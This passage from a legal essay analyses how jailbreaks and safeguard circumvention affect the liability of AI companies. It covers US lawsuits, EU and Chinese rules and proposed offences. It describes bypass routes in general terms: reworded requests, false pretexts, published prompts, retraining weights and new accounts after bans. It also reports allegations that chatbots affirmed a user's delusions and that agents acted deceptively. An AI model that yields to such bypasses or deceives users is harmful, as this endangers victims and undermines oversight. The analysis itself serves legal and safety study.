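In February 2026 the court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI so that one judge can deal with the questions they share, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Raines' case is among them. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December, the families were still fighting over whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

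### When misuse or modification is a defence

The Raines rely partly on product liability law, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if the company was careful. A product has a design defect if it is more dangerous than ordinary users would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a risk that it knew about or could have discovered.

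It is not settled whether a chatbot is a product. Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically treated software as a service. But in the most important early ruling, in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product claims over the suicide of her 14-year-old son against Character.AI, a company that offers conversations with invented characters. The judge allowed the claims only where they concerned the design of the app rather than the ideas expressed in the chats. The parties later settled, so no appeal court reviewed the decision.

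If a chatbot is a product, California allows only a narrow defence of misuse. Under the state's standard jury instructions, the defendant must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that the misuse should therefore count as the only cause of the harm. This is presumably why OpenAI called Adam's use "unforeseeable". OpenAI will find it difficult to persuade a jury that it could not reasonably have foreseen teenagers using ChatGPT without permission, or users giving false reasons for their questions. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the compensation, because the jury can weigh the user's fault against the maker's.

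A related defence is that somebody substantially modified the product after the maker sold it. The leading case in New York, *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), concerned a moulding machine with a safety gate. The factory that bought it cut a hole in the gate, and a 17-year-old worker was badly injured when his hand went through it. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". In 1998 the same court limited the defence, holding that a manufacturer that is not liable for the design may still have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard.

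The New York rule fits well when a user downloads a model and retrains it until it no longer refuses. Retraining the model this way is like cutting a hole in the gate, and it makes no difference whether it took ten minutes or thirty hours. Whether the developer warned about retraining would hardly matter, because someone who removes a model's refusals on purpose already knows what they were for.

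The rule fits a jailbreak of a hosted service badly, because the user's words do not change the model. It stays on the company's machines, and the next customer gets the same one. An operator that knows about a published jailbreak and leaves it working is more like the factory that kept running the machine with a hole in the gate than the manufacturer that sold it intact.

Failure to warn is probably the weakest claim for a user who jailbreaks a model, since a refusal is a kind of warning. It may help the user's victims even less. A warning on the screen would not have saved the pensioner, because only the fraudster could have read it.

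No American court seems to have applied either defence to a jailbroken model.

### Eighteen hundred refusals

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured dozens more in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Families of the victims filed seven suits in a federal court in San Francisco that April. They say OpenAI had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning" and never reported her to the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI had banned the account in 2025 and has said she later opened another.

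On 7 December, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article, reports that OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused the user's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs say that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI denies this and says that she complained about the newer versions after a series of cautious answers.

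These figures are good evidence against the claim that ChatGPT had no working safeguards. They would be better evidence if they included the number of times it answered, because a user who is refused 1,800 times may still have got what she wanted on the next attempt.

The figures help OpenAI much less against the claim that it should have called the police. Each time its system refused, it had identified a request that it should not answer, and all of those requests came from one person. A user who keeps trying to get round a hosted model's safeguards does so on the company's own machines, so the company can learn more about her with each attempt.

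OpenAI argues that even if it had known of the danger, it had no legal duty to warn anyone. In a 1976 case, a patient had told a psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later did. California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people in such danger. OpenAI says it has no such "special duty". A therapist has a professional relationship with each patient, which a chatbot company does not have with its users. But many people now confide in chatbots as they would in a therapist, and the company had already singled this user out. No court has yet decided whether an AI company can have a duty to report a user to the police.

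Opening a new account after a ban also gets round a safeguard, and it takes no skill. If the jury ever hears about it, OpenAI can present it as evasion. The families can reply that a ban is barely a safeguard if anyone can escape it by opening a new account.

### Questions that ChatGPT simply answered

Two people died in a shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. Phoenix Ikner, then 20, has pleaded not guilty to the killings. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to state authorities, ChatGPT gave the gunman information about when and where he would find the most victims, and about the gun and ammunition. Neither side appears to say that he jailbroke ChatGPT.

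Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the dead, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026 for negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. She argues that OpenAI put user engagement and profit ahead of safety, and that the unsafe product was "a substantial factor in causing the harm", according to her complaint as quoted by CyberScoop. Mall (2026), another plaintiff, sued in July. A survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

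In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss one of these suits. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi has since told the court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court seems not to have ruled on either point by early December.

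Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) defends OpenAI on the ground that ChatGPT gave neutral information in reply to questions that did not obviously show murderous intent. That is persuasive for a question about when a campus building is busy, which any student might ask. It is less persuasive for another question the article discusses, about whether a mass shooting gets more media attention if it involves several children. Researchers and reporters might ask that too, but few would also want advice about ammunition. Whether OpenAI could have known the user's intent depends on how close together the questions came and whether anything was checking them as a group.

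In the Florida shooting case, OpenAI argues that the user's questions gave it no reason to suspect anything. In the Tumbler Ridge shooting cases, it argues that it repeatedly refused the user's requests. Both can be true, because the users behaved differently. But if neither innocent questions nor 1,800 refusals can create a duty to warn, it is hard to imagine what user behaviour would.

A jailbreak could have helped either side in the Florida case. If the gunman had disguised his questions, OpenAI could have argued more convincingly that it was deceived. If the system had first refused him and he had then found a way round it, the refusal would have been evidence that the system had detected the danger.

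Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, separately opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. On 1 June the state sued the company and Altman, accusing them of failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous and of aiding and abetting mass shooters, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. On 28 September Uthmeier asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it added safety measures (Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). By early December, it appears that OpenAI had not been charged and the judge had not ruled on that request.

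Mall's complaint opens by quoting Uthmeier: "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." Prosecutors would need to prove that the company or its staff committed a crime, and Florida, too, punishes people who help with a crime only if they intended it to happen. Even strong evidence that OpenAI neglected safety to attract users would not prove that anyone there intended a shooting.

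In other cases the user appears to have been deluded. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. The plaintiffs in the suits over their deaths allege that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI failed in April 2026 to stop the federal suit from proceeding alongside a similar state suit, but the judge did not rule on liability, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

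Arguments about misuse look especially weak in this case. Soelberg's mother never accepted the terms of use or typed a prompt, and he apparently did not need to trick the chatbot into agreeing with him. His delusions also make it harder to argue that the killing was a free and informed act that broke the chain of causation.

### The Grok pictures

The lawsuits over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, are closest to the example of the colleague's picture. Around the turn of 2026, users on X replied to photographs of women with a short request, and Grok posted revealing pictures of them. The writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York in January, saying that Grok kept producing sexualised pictures of her after she had objected. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any claim there.

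A South Carolina woman filed a proposed class action in California the same month, arguing that xAI had left out safeguards that other companies use. In March, Tennessee teenagers sued over sexual images of them that somebody had made with xAI's technology.

Musk gave a different account in public. He wrote in January that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, but that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes make it do something unexpected, which the company would then fix. Such hacking may explain some of the worst images, but not the cases where people typed a short request under a photograph and got what they had asked for.

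After an outcry, xAI first limited the feature to paying users, then said it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The plaintiffs want to use this as proof that a safer design was possible earlier. American federal courts generally do not let juries treat a later repair as proof that the earlier product was defective, because that would discourage repairs. They can allow the evidence if the defendant disputes that the repair was feasible, so xAI would be unwise to argue that better filters were impossible.

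No court seems to have ruled on xAI's liability by December 2026. If the plaintiffs' account is right, there were almost no safeguards to get round, so the user's effort should matter little in these cases. A user who later got past the new restrictions would raise a different question, but only if the restrictions were effective. A filter that users can evade by slightly changing their wording barely changes the position.

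### The suits by eight states

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, accusing it of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and that some of the states criticise safeguards as easy to get round. The states also allege that ChatGPT helped users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

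They want penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change ChatGPT and strengthen its protections for users. Some also ask the courts to restrict work on AI models that improve themselves, as Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports.

A jailbreak plays a different role in these suits than in the families' suits, because these mostly rest on consumer protection law and mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading people about its product. A state can often win penalties without proving that any particular conversation injured anyone, so OpenAI gains less by arguing that a user caused the harm. If a user got past ChatGPT's safeguards in a minute, that is evidence for the state, because it suggests that OpenAI's assurances were false.

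If a user needed thirty hours to get round the safeguards, that would be evidence for OpenAI, provided it had not promised too much. Given the UK AI Security Institute's results, any promise of complete protection would be false. OpenAI was more careful in its reply to the suits, saying that no system can be perfect and describing its protections for young people as "industry-leading".

The states also complain about AI agents that act deceptively or commit computer crimes against the user's wishes. Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests these agents, and a company can hardly blame a user's jailbreak for what its agents did during its own tests.

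The suits were less than two months old in early December, and no court seems to have ruled on them.

### Does Section 230 cover what a model writes?

OpenAI has pleaded Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in the Raine case, according to Lawler's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations*. This 1996 federal law bars courts from treating the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by somebody else, so websites are not liable for most of what other people post on them.

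AI companies have difficulty relying on the statute because it protects a service only from liability for information provided by another "information content provider", which it defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. ChatGPT's replies to Adam Raine were not posts by another user. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that the statute would not protect text generated by AI, and the two politicians who drafted it have said the same, though their remarks do not bind courts.

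OpenAI might answer that a chatbot only rearranges what its users and its training data provide. A jailbreak seems to strengthen that argument, since the user has worked to get output that the company tried to prevent. But several people can be responsible "in part" for the same text, and a company that is partly responsible has no protection for it. The user's thirty hours of work may therefore make the user an author of the output while OpenAI remains one too.

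How much of the content the user supplied matters more than how hard the user worked to get round the safeguards. If someone pastes in a libel and asks for better grammar, the company can plausibly say that the harmful content came from somebody else. That argument is weaker when a fraudster asks for a script for posing as a bank, because the fraudster supplies little more than the idea.

In the Character.AI case, the company argued that the First Amendment barred all the private claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The judge was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. No court has decided whether Section 230 covers text that a model generates.

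Plaintiffs try to avoid the question by suing over the product's design, arguing that features such as a humanlike manner and a long memory are the company's own conduct rather than anyone's speech. An article on Mondaq describes this strategy and one of its limits, which is that New York's product liability law requires a physical injury. For that reason, a federal court there dismissed claims that an online platform was addictive. If courts applied that rule to image generators, the colleague would have no product liability claim in New York, however badly the service was designed.

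If Florida's criminal investigation leads to a prosecution, OpenAI could also raise Section 230 as a defence, because the statute makes an exception for federal criminal law but not for state criminal law.

### Why the courts have not reached the user's effort

According to the Mondaq article, AI companies defend themselves in two stages. They first argue immunity and free speech, and turn to ordinary questions of product liability only if the claims survive. Arguments about how a user got round a safeguard almost always come in the second stage, because they depend on chat logs and expert evidence, and a judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally has to assume that the plaintiff's account is true.

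A company that wins at the first stage never has to prove that a user jailbroke its model, and the Character.AI case settled before a jury could consider what the boy had done. Courts have therefore not decided whether giving a chatbot a false reason is misuse, whether a company can use a jailbreak it expected as a defence, or how a jury should weigh a user's determination against a weak filter.

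The chat logs may become public before any jury sees them. A federal judge refused to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations fully sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, days before OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits.

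## What must a developer have done before the user's effort counts in its favour?

A user's thirty hours of work can count in the company's favour only if the company's safeguards made that work necessary and were good enough. No legislature seems to have set a minimum number of hours that a safeguard must hold. Existing rules require companies to take steps such as testing their models by attacking them or acting on complaints, and most apply only to some companies or some kinds of harm.

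### The largest models in Europe

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Regulators presume that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models as Search Engines*). Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including attacks by testers, and record the results. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and protect the model against theft.

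In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that supplies the detail. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter commits them to building safeguards that can withstand deliberate attack, including jailbreaks and retraining, and to taking account of how they release the model. A developer that publishes its weights would therefore need something more lasting than filters, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or else would have to not publish them.

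These duties hardly cover the cases of the pensioner and the colleague. The code lists four risks that signatories must always examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer could handle all four well and still have a chatbot that writes scripts for bank scams when a user rewords the request.

Many operators also fall outside Article 55. A small service for undressing people in photographs probably runs on a model below the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Zheng's team in Yuyao, which got its results mainly by rewriting a system prompt, would have used far less than that.

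### What testers have managed

In a 2025 paper on filters that guard against questions about weapons, Anthropic reported that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none had found a jailbreak that worked on most of the forbidden questions. The company then held a public test of a later version, in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours. Four got through every stage, one of them with a single general method.

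These totals make the safeguards sound harder to beat than they were for any one person. The average tester spent about sixteen hours on the prototype and eleven on the later version, so the user who works for thirty hours is more persistent than most of them. About one in 85 participants in the public test got all the way through. The prototype refused many harmless requests, so the second test is a fairer guide to a product people would want to use.

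A company could cite such figures in court, but only for the subject it tested. The UK AI Security Institute often found safeguards much weaker outside biology. If the colleague sued over her picture, evidence of how well the company protected its chatbot against questions about nerve gas would be nearly irrelevant. Developers seem to publish far less about how long their safeguards hold against requests for fraud scripts or sexual images.

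### The new Product Liability Directive

A second EU law, the new Product Liability Directive, lets injured people bring their own claims over products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. They must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but, as in American product liability law, they need not prove carelessness. Software counts as a product even if people only use it over the internet, though free, open-source software supplied outside any business does not.

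A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, or than the law requires. Judges must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as misuse by a child or by a machine operator who loses concentration. A teenager's use of a false excuse to get past a chatbot's refusals fits that description well, but a fraudster's thirty-hour effort to get past them does not obviously fit.

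Under Article 13, a company's liability to the victim does not shrink when a defect and a third party cause the harm together. The preamble gives the example of a person who exploits a security weakness in a product, which is close to a jailbreak.

The two rules are compatible if the public is entitled to expect protection against some deliberate attacks but not all. The user's effort then matters when the court decides whether the product was defective, but it cannot reduce the victim's award. If a jailbreak published months earlier still worked, the court could find a defect, and the company would owe the victim the whole sum, even though the user did something much worse. The company could then try to recover a share from the user, if the user had any money. If the safeguards failed only after thirty hours of skilled work, the court might well find no defect, and the company would owe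 nothing under the directive.

The result is different when the injured person is the one who bypassed the safeguards. Article 13 lets courts reduce compensation for the injured person's own fault, so a company could still argue for a smaller award in a case like Adam Raine's. It could not rely on terms of use that exclude its liability, because the directive makes them ineffective even against the user.

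Companies also remain responsible for defects that appear after release if they could have prevented them with an update. An operator that left a published jailbreak working for six months would struggle to defend itself by arguing that the model was safe when released. It could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has ruled out that defence.

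The directive eases the claimant's burden of proof too. Judges can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it does not. They must also presume one if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Article 55 might count as such a rule. If so, a developer that skipped the testing it requires could have to prove that its model was safe.

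However, the pensioner gets nothing from the directive, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss. The colleague could claim only if the picture caused a medically recognised psychological illness, since an invasion of privacy is not enough. If a runaway agent disabled a hospital's computers, harmed patients could sue but the hospital could not, because only human beings can claim under the directive.

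AI companies will probably also argue that a chatbot's answer is information rather than a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a product liability claim by a newspaper reader who had followed a printed health tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. A claimant could answer that the defect in a chatbot is a missing safeguard rather than the words, but no court seems to have decided this.

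### Notice in China

The producer responsibility rule that counted against the Alien Chat developers is Article 9 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI. The measures also require providers to stop generating illegal content once they discover it, to retrain the model or take similar steps, and to act against users who break the law.

Chinese courts have had more specific guidance for civil cases since 7 September 2026, when the Supreme People's Court published its opinion (最高人民法院, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). Unless a statute provides otherwise, a defendant is liable only if at fault. Under Article 3, judges should consider, among other things, what developers and providers did to prevent the harm, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the damage. The Passau lawyers' question about state-of-the-art measures is similar.

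Article 7 directly addresses users who manipulate a model into violating someone's rights, such as those to reputation or privacy. A user who "maliciously induces" such content, for instance by entering infringing prompts, is liable for the harm. The provider can also be liable if the victim notifies it and it does not take timely action to stop generating the content or block the instructions that produced it. The notice must include preliminary evidence and the victim's real identity.

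In Article 7, "maliciously" describes the user's purpose, and the article does not mention effort or skill, so one plain request for a defamatory story could be enough. The provider's liability depends on what it does after the notice, so its position is nearly the same whether a user tricked the model or the model made up the falsehood unprompted. The Civil Code provision behind this rule makes a provider share liability only for the additional harm that follows its failure to act.

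Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026) summarises the rule as a safe harbour, in which a provider can avoid paying compensation by promptly deleting the content after a notice, but it leaves out an important exception. According to 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article in the court system's newspaper, the judges who approved the opinion did not rule out applying another provision of the Civil Code, which makes a provider jointly liable, even without a notice, if it knew or should have known of the violation and did nothing. The opinion has no separate article on this, but its drafters discussed it in a published commentary. The provision could well apply to an image service that ignored a well-known jailbreak for six months.

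Si Yanli, a senior official at the court, justified the notice rule by saying that providers cannot foresee what users will type or review every result. That is true of human reviewers, but a provider with automatic filters can do much more than wait for complaints. The notice rule also comes too late for the colleague, because she cannot complain about a picture until somebody has made it and she has heard of it. The opinion also allows her to then ask the court for an urgent order against both the user and the AI service.

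The opinion fits awkwardly with the Alien Chat judgment, because the opinion's drafters thought AI services were similar enough to ordinary websites to apply the same notice rule. Courts could therefore treat a Chinese company as a producer in a criminal case and as something like a host in a victim's lawsuit.

The court gave more detail about control in copyright cases. *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (刘, 2026) reports that Li Jian, one of the court's judges, said each party's responsibility should match its control and its duty of care. Judges are to consider each party's part in generating the content, who supplied the training data, what precautions the parties took and who profited. A developer that denies infringement must produce evidence about its training data and how the model works, because outsiders cannot get it.

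The opinion treats open-source software more leniently. According to 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), courts may find that someone who gives away code modules and has publicly disclosed their functions and safety risks is not liable. If judges treat model weights the same way, a user who downloads and retrains a model may be the only person who can be held liable.

The closest thing to a jailbreak offence in the opinion concerns cars. A driver can be prosecuted if they switch on driver assistance, use a privately fitted accessory to evade the system's monitoring and cause an accident. The driver may have needed no skill to fit the accessory.

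### Proposals in the United States

The American debate has been more about who should be liable than about what counts as adequate safeguards. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in autumn 2026 several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when people misuse them. The senators argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents and other harms. Much of that incentive would disappear if makers could not defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable care, because a developer whose safeguards held for thirty hours would be no better off than one whose safeguards held for a minute.

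Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, wants a state law with heavy fines, payments to victims and monitorship for companies whose chatbots "participate in criminal activity". Under a monitorship, an outsider watches how a company behaves, often for years. That might improve safeguards more than a fine would, since the monitor could see whether the company fixes the jailbreaks it learns about. But the law would need to define "participate" carefully. A chatbot that tells someone who goes on to commit a shooting when a campus building is busy may or may not be participating in the crime. One that a fraudster has jailbroken into writing a bank script surely participates in some sense, however good its safeguards were.

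Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. These duties resemble those in Article 55 and help the pensioner as little. Another California law, also in force since that month, bars companies from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that a user caused it.

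Federal law now also requires online platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Like the Chinese notice rule, this helps only after the harm has begun. The American law is also narrower because it covers the published image, while a Chinese provider may have to block the instructions that produced it.

### Making the bypass itself a crime

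Krook proposes a new offence for users who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards. He says it would give legal force to the safeguards that governments require of developers, but could also burden people who jailbreak models for research or other harmless reasons.

A criminal offence of jailbreaking would add little against a fraudster, who is guilty of fraud anyway. It would mainly reach people who get past the safeguards and then do nothing illegal, the cases where it is hardest to justify. Companies block a good deal of lawful material, such as erotic fiction or frank medical advice, so a broad offence would make it a crime to get around a company's content preferences. Requiring an intention to commit some other crime would solve this, but in England such an offence would overlap with existing ones.

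Since 1998, American copyright law has generally prohibited breaking a digital lock that controls access to a protected work, with exceptions that include some security testing. Courts have applied the ban even to locks that were easy to break. If legislators copied that approach for AI, the criminal law would protect a company with a weak filter as much as one with an excellent filter.

Under Krook's approach, a developer that pleads a jailbreak as an intervening act would have to prove who the user was, that the user jailbroke the model and, possibly, that the developer had sufficient safeguards. The defence would be open only for sophisticated jailbreaks, because he thinks it would be unconscionable for developers with weak safeguards to use it.

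Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense for a hosted service, since the developer or operator has the logs. Requiring the developer to identify the user seems too strict. A company can tell from its logs that somebody spent thirty hours defeating every filter, even if that person paid with a stolen card, and whether the company took enough care does not depend on who the person was. The requirement would encourage companies to check who their customers are, but everyone who asks a chatbot an embarrassing question would lose their anonymity. Krook also leaves "sophisticated" undefined. A prompt that took weeks to devise should not still count as sophisticated once the company has had months to block it.

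For systemic risks, such as help with a biological attack, Krook sees a case for strict liability, under which a developer would be guilty even if it was not careless. He compares this to the rules for chemical plants that pollute rivers. One difficulty he mentions is that jailbreaks still work after some twenty years of research on such attacks, and researchers may already be trying as hard as they can. Under strict liability, no safeguard would be enough for an acquittal, though a judge could consider good ones when setting the fine.

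Krook expects industry standards to become important in ordinary negligence claims. English courts do not normally find professionals careless if they followed a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts, as long as the practice withstands logical scrutiny. A developer could therefore point to common standards for testing and outside audits. But if every company left published jailbreaks working for six months, none could defend itself by showing that the others did the same.

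## At what point does jailbreak effort shift responsibility?

No statute or judgment yet sets a number of hours after which responsibility passes from the company to the user. But courts have tests for control, complicity, intervening acts and product misuse, and each test gives a result for every route to the bank script and the colleague's picture. Suppose one company both trained and runs the chatbot, except on the last route, where it only published the weights.

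### Four routes, four tests

The user controls both the fraud and the making of the picture, whichever route they take. The company would share control over the picture only if it had steered its service towards such pictures, as the Yuyao operators did when they rewrote their model's instructions so that they could sell pornography. If one reworded request is enough to get the picture, the company may have steered the service, or it may just have protected it badly. The user's small effort is a reason to examine the company's prompts and advertising, but it doesn't prove that the company steered the service.

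Complicity depends on what the company's managers knew and intended. Krook thinks a jailbreak helps the developer, because the developer can say that it built in safety features to prevent crimes and the user bypassed them. That argument is convincing when the user spent thirty hours on the jailbreak. Taken literally, though, it would also protect a company whose only safety feature was a filter that any synonym could defeat. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues avoid this problem because their lawyers would consider whether the safeguards had reduced the risk to a tolerable level. A company that let a published jailbreak work for months would have trouble showing that its safeguards had done so.

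In the fraud case, the user's call breaks the chain of causation unless the company had a duty to guard against such calls. In the picture case, the chain probably breaks only if the user downloaded and retrained the model, because the developer's involvement then ended long before the request.

In California, product misuse is a defence only if it was extraordinary and unforeseeable, and rewording a request or pasting in a known prompt doesn't qualify. On a hosted service, the company's best case is a jailbreak that took thirty hours, but a company that hires experts to attack its own model can hardly call a determined attacker extraordinary. If someone retrained the model, New York's rule on modified products would probably protect the developer, even if it foresaw the retraining.

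| | Reworded request | Thirty hours | Pasted prompt | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the fraud? | User | User | User | User |
| Who controls the making of the picture? | User, and the company if it steered the service that way | User | User | User |
| Is anyone at the company an accomplice? | Possibly, if managers knew of the weakness and accepted it | Very unlikely | Possibly, if managers knew of the prompt and left it working | Very unlikely, unless the developer built or promoted the model for this use |
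| Does the user's act break the chain in the fraud? | Yes, unless the company had a duty to guard against it | Yes, unless the company had a duty to guard against it | Yes, unless the company had a duty to guard against it | Yes, and such a duty is much less likely |
| Does it break the chain for the picture? | Probably not | Probably not, though the company may not have been careless | Probably not | Probably |
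| Can the company plead misuse or modification? | Weakly | Arguably | Weakly | Strongly |

The answers about control and intervening acts hardly change whether a jailbreak takes one minute or thirty hours. The answers about complicity and misuse do change, but mainly because an easy jailbreak suggests that the safeguards were poor and that managers may have known it. The answers are most distinctive for an altered model, because the developer can no longer see or stop what the user does with it, even if retraining it took only an afternoon.

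### What thirty hours of work can prove

Effort is better understood as evidence, and it can be evidence of at least four things.

Jailbreak effort is most obviously evidence of the user's purpose. Persistence makes the user easier to convict and may lengthen the sentence, but it doesn't reduce the company's fault. A guard who falls asleep is just as careless whether the burglar planned the job for a day or a year.

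Effort is much weaker evidence of control, as the Munich judges' view of the 176 identical prompts suggests. A user who spends thirty hours getting past a refusal and then accepts the first image has shaped very little of the picture, unlike one who spends those hours adjusting the colleague's pose and expression.

A long search may also suggest that the company could not have foreseen the method, if the method was new. But the search may have taken so long because the user never read a paper that had described the method a year earlier. The method's first publication date would therefore be better evidence of what the company could have foreseen than the number of hours this user needed.

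Finally, effort is relevant to the burden of preventing the harm. American judges sometimes apply a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under this formula, a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

Suppose that closing a weakness would cost the chatbot company 100,000 euros a year, including the value lost when a stricter filter wrongly refuses harmless requests. While the weakness takes thirty skilled hours to find, perhaps two fraudsters a year use it, and each takes 20,000 euros from a pensioner. The expected loss is 40,000 euros a year, which is less than the cost of the fix, so leaving the weakness open is not careless by this formula. Then somebody publishes the method and 300 fraudsters copy it. The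 expected loss rises to six million euros while the cost of the fix stays the same, so leaving the weakness open is now very careless.

The figures are invented, and a real company would have to guess them. It would also have to put a monetary value on the colleague's humiliation, which is harder than counting a pensioner's savings. But the calculation shows why effort matters when judging whether a company took enough care, because effort affects how many people will succeed in jailbreaking the model.

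Stopping one user can be much easier than fixing the weakness they are trying to exploit. A user who tries once every two minutes for thirty hours makes 900 attempts, and if only the last succeeds, the company's system has refused the same person 899 times. Closing that account would take almost no effort. A jailbreak that takes thirty hours may therefore be evidence of poor monitoring as well as a good filter, as the families in the Tumbler Ridge cases could argue about ChatGPT's 1,800 refusals.

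The company could answer that the user may have spread the attempts over many accounts, or practised on a downloaded model and used the hosted one only at the end. It could add that some persistent users are researchers or novelists, and an automatic ban would hit them too. Still, while the same thirty hours can help the company by proving the user's criminal purpose and suggesting that the method was hard to foresee, they can also show that the company had 899 warnings.

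### A threshold in hours

The law could set a threshold, so that a company is not liable if the user needed more than, say, ten hours to jailbreak the model. The main advantage would be certainty. The company could have experts attack the model before release to estimate roughly whether it met the threshold. A court could often find the time in the logs and would not have to rule on the design of filters. Krook suggests a similar defence, limited to sophisticated jailbreaks, but proposes no number.

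Published jailbreaks are the most familiar difficulty with judging responsibility by effort. The author of one may have worked for thirty hours, but the next user needs only a few seconds. A test based on the author's effort would protect a company that has known about the method for months, while one based on the copier's effort would make a company liable on the day of publication, before it could react.

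Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, suggested that researchers borrow a scoring method from software security. It rates how easy an attack is to discover separately from how easy it is to carry out, and also considers the damage, the attack's reliability and the number of people affected. A threshold for responsibility set in hours of effort combines discovery with use, although a published jailbreak takes thousands of times longer to discover than to use.

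A threshold measured in hours would also make the company's liability depend on the user's skill. Suppose an expert finds a weakness in a chatbot in ten minutes, a novice finds the same one in thirty hours, and each then takes 20,000 euros from a pensioner. Under a ten-hour threshold, only the expert's victim could sue the company, although the company did the same thing in both cases.

A threshold would also reward companies for weaknesses that are hard to find but easy to use. Suppose a company forgets to switch off an old, unfiltered version of its model at an unadvertised address. A user might need thirty hours to find it, but then only one plain request to get the bank script. The threshold could protect the company even though it did nothing to deserve protection. A competitor that invited outsiders to test its safeguards and publish the results could look worse, because its weaknesses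 would become widely known sooner.

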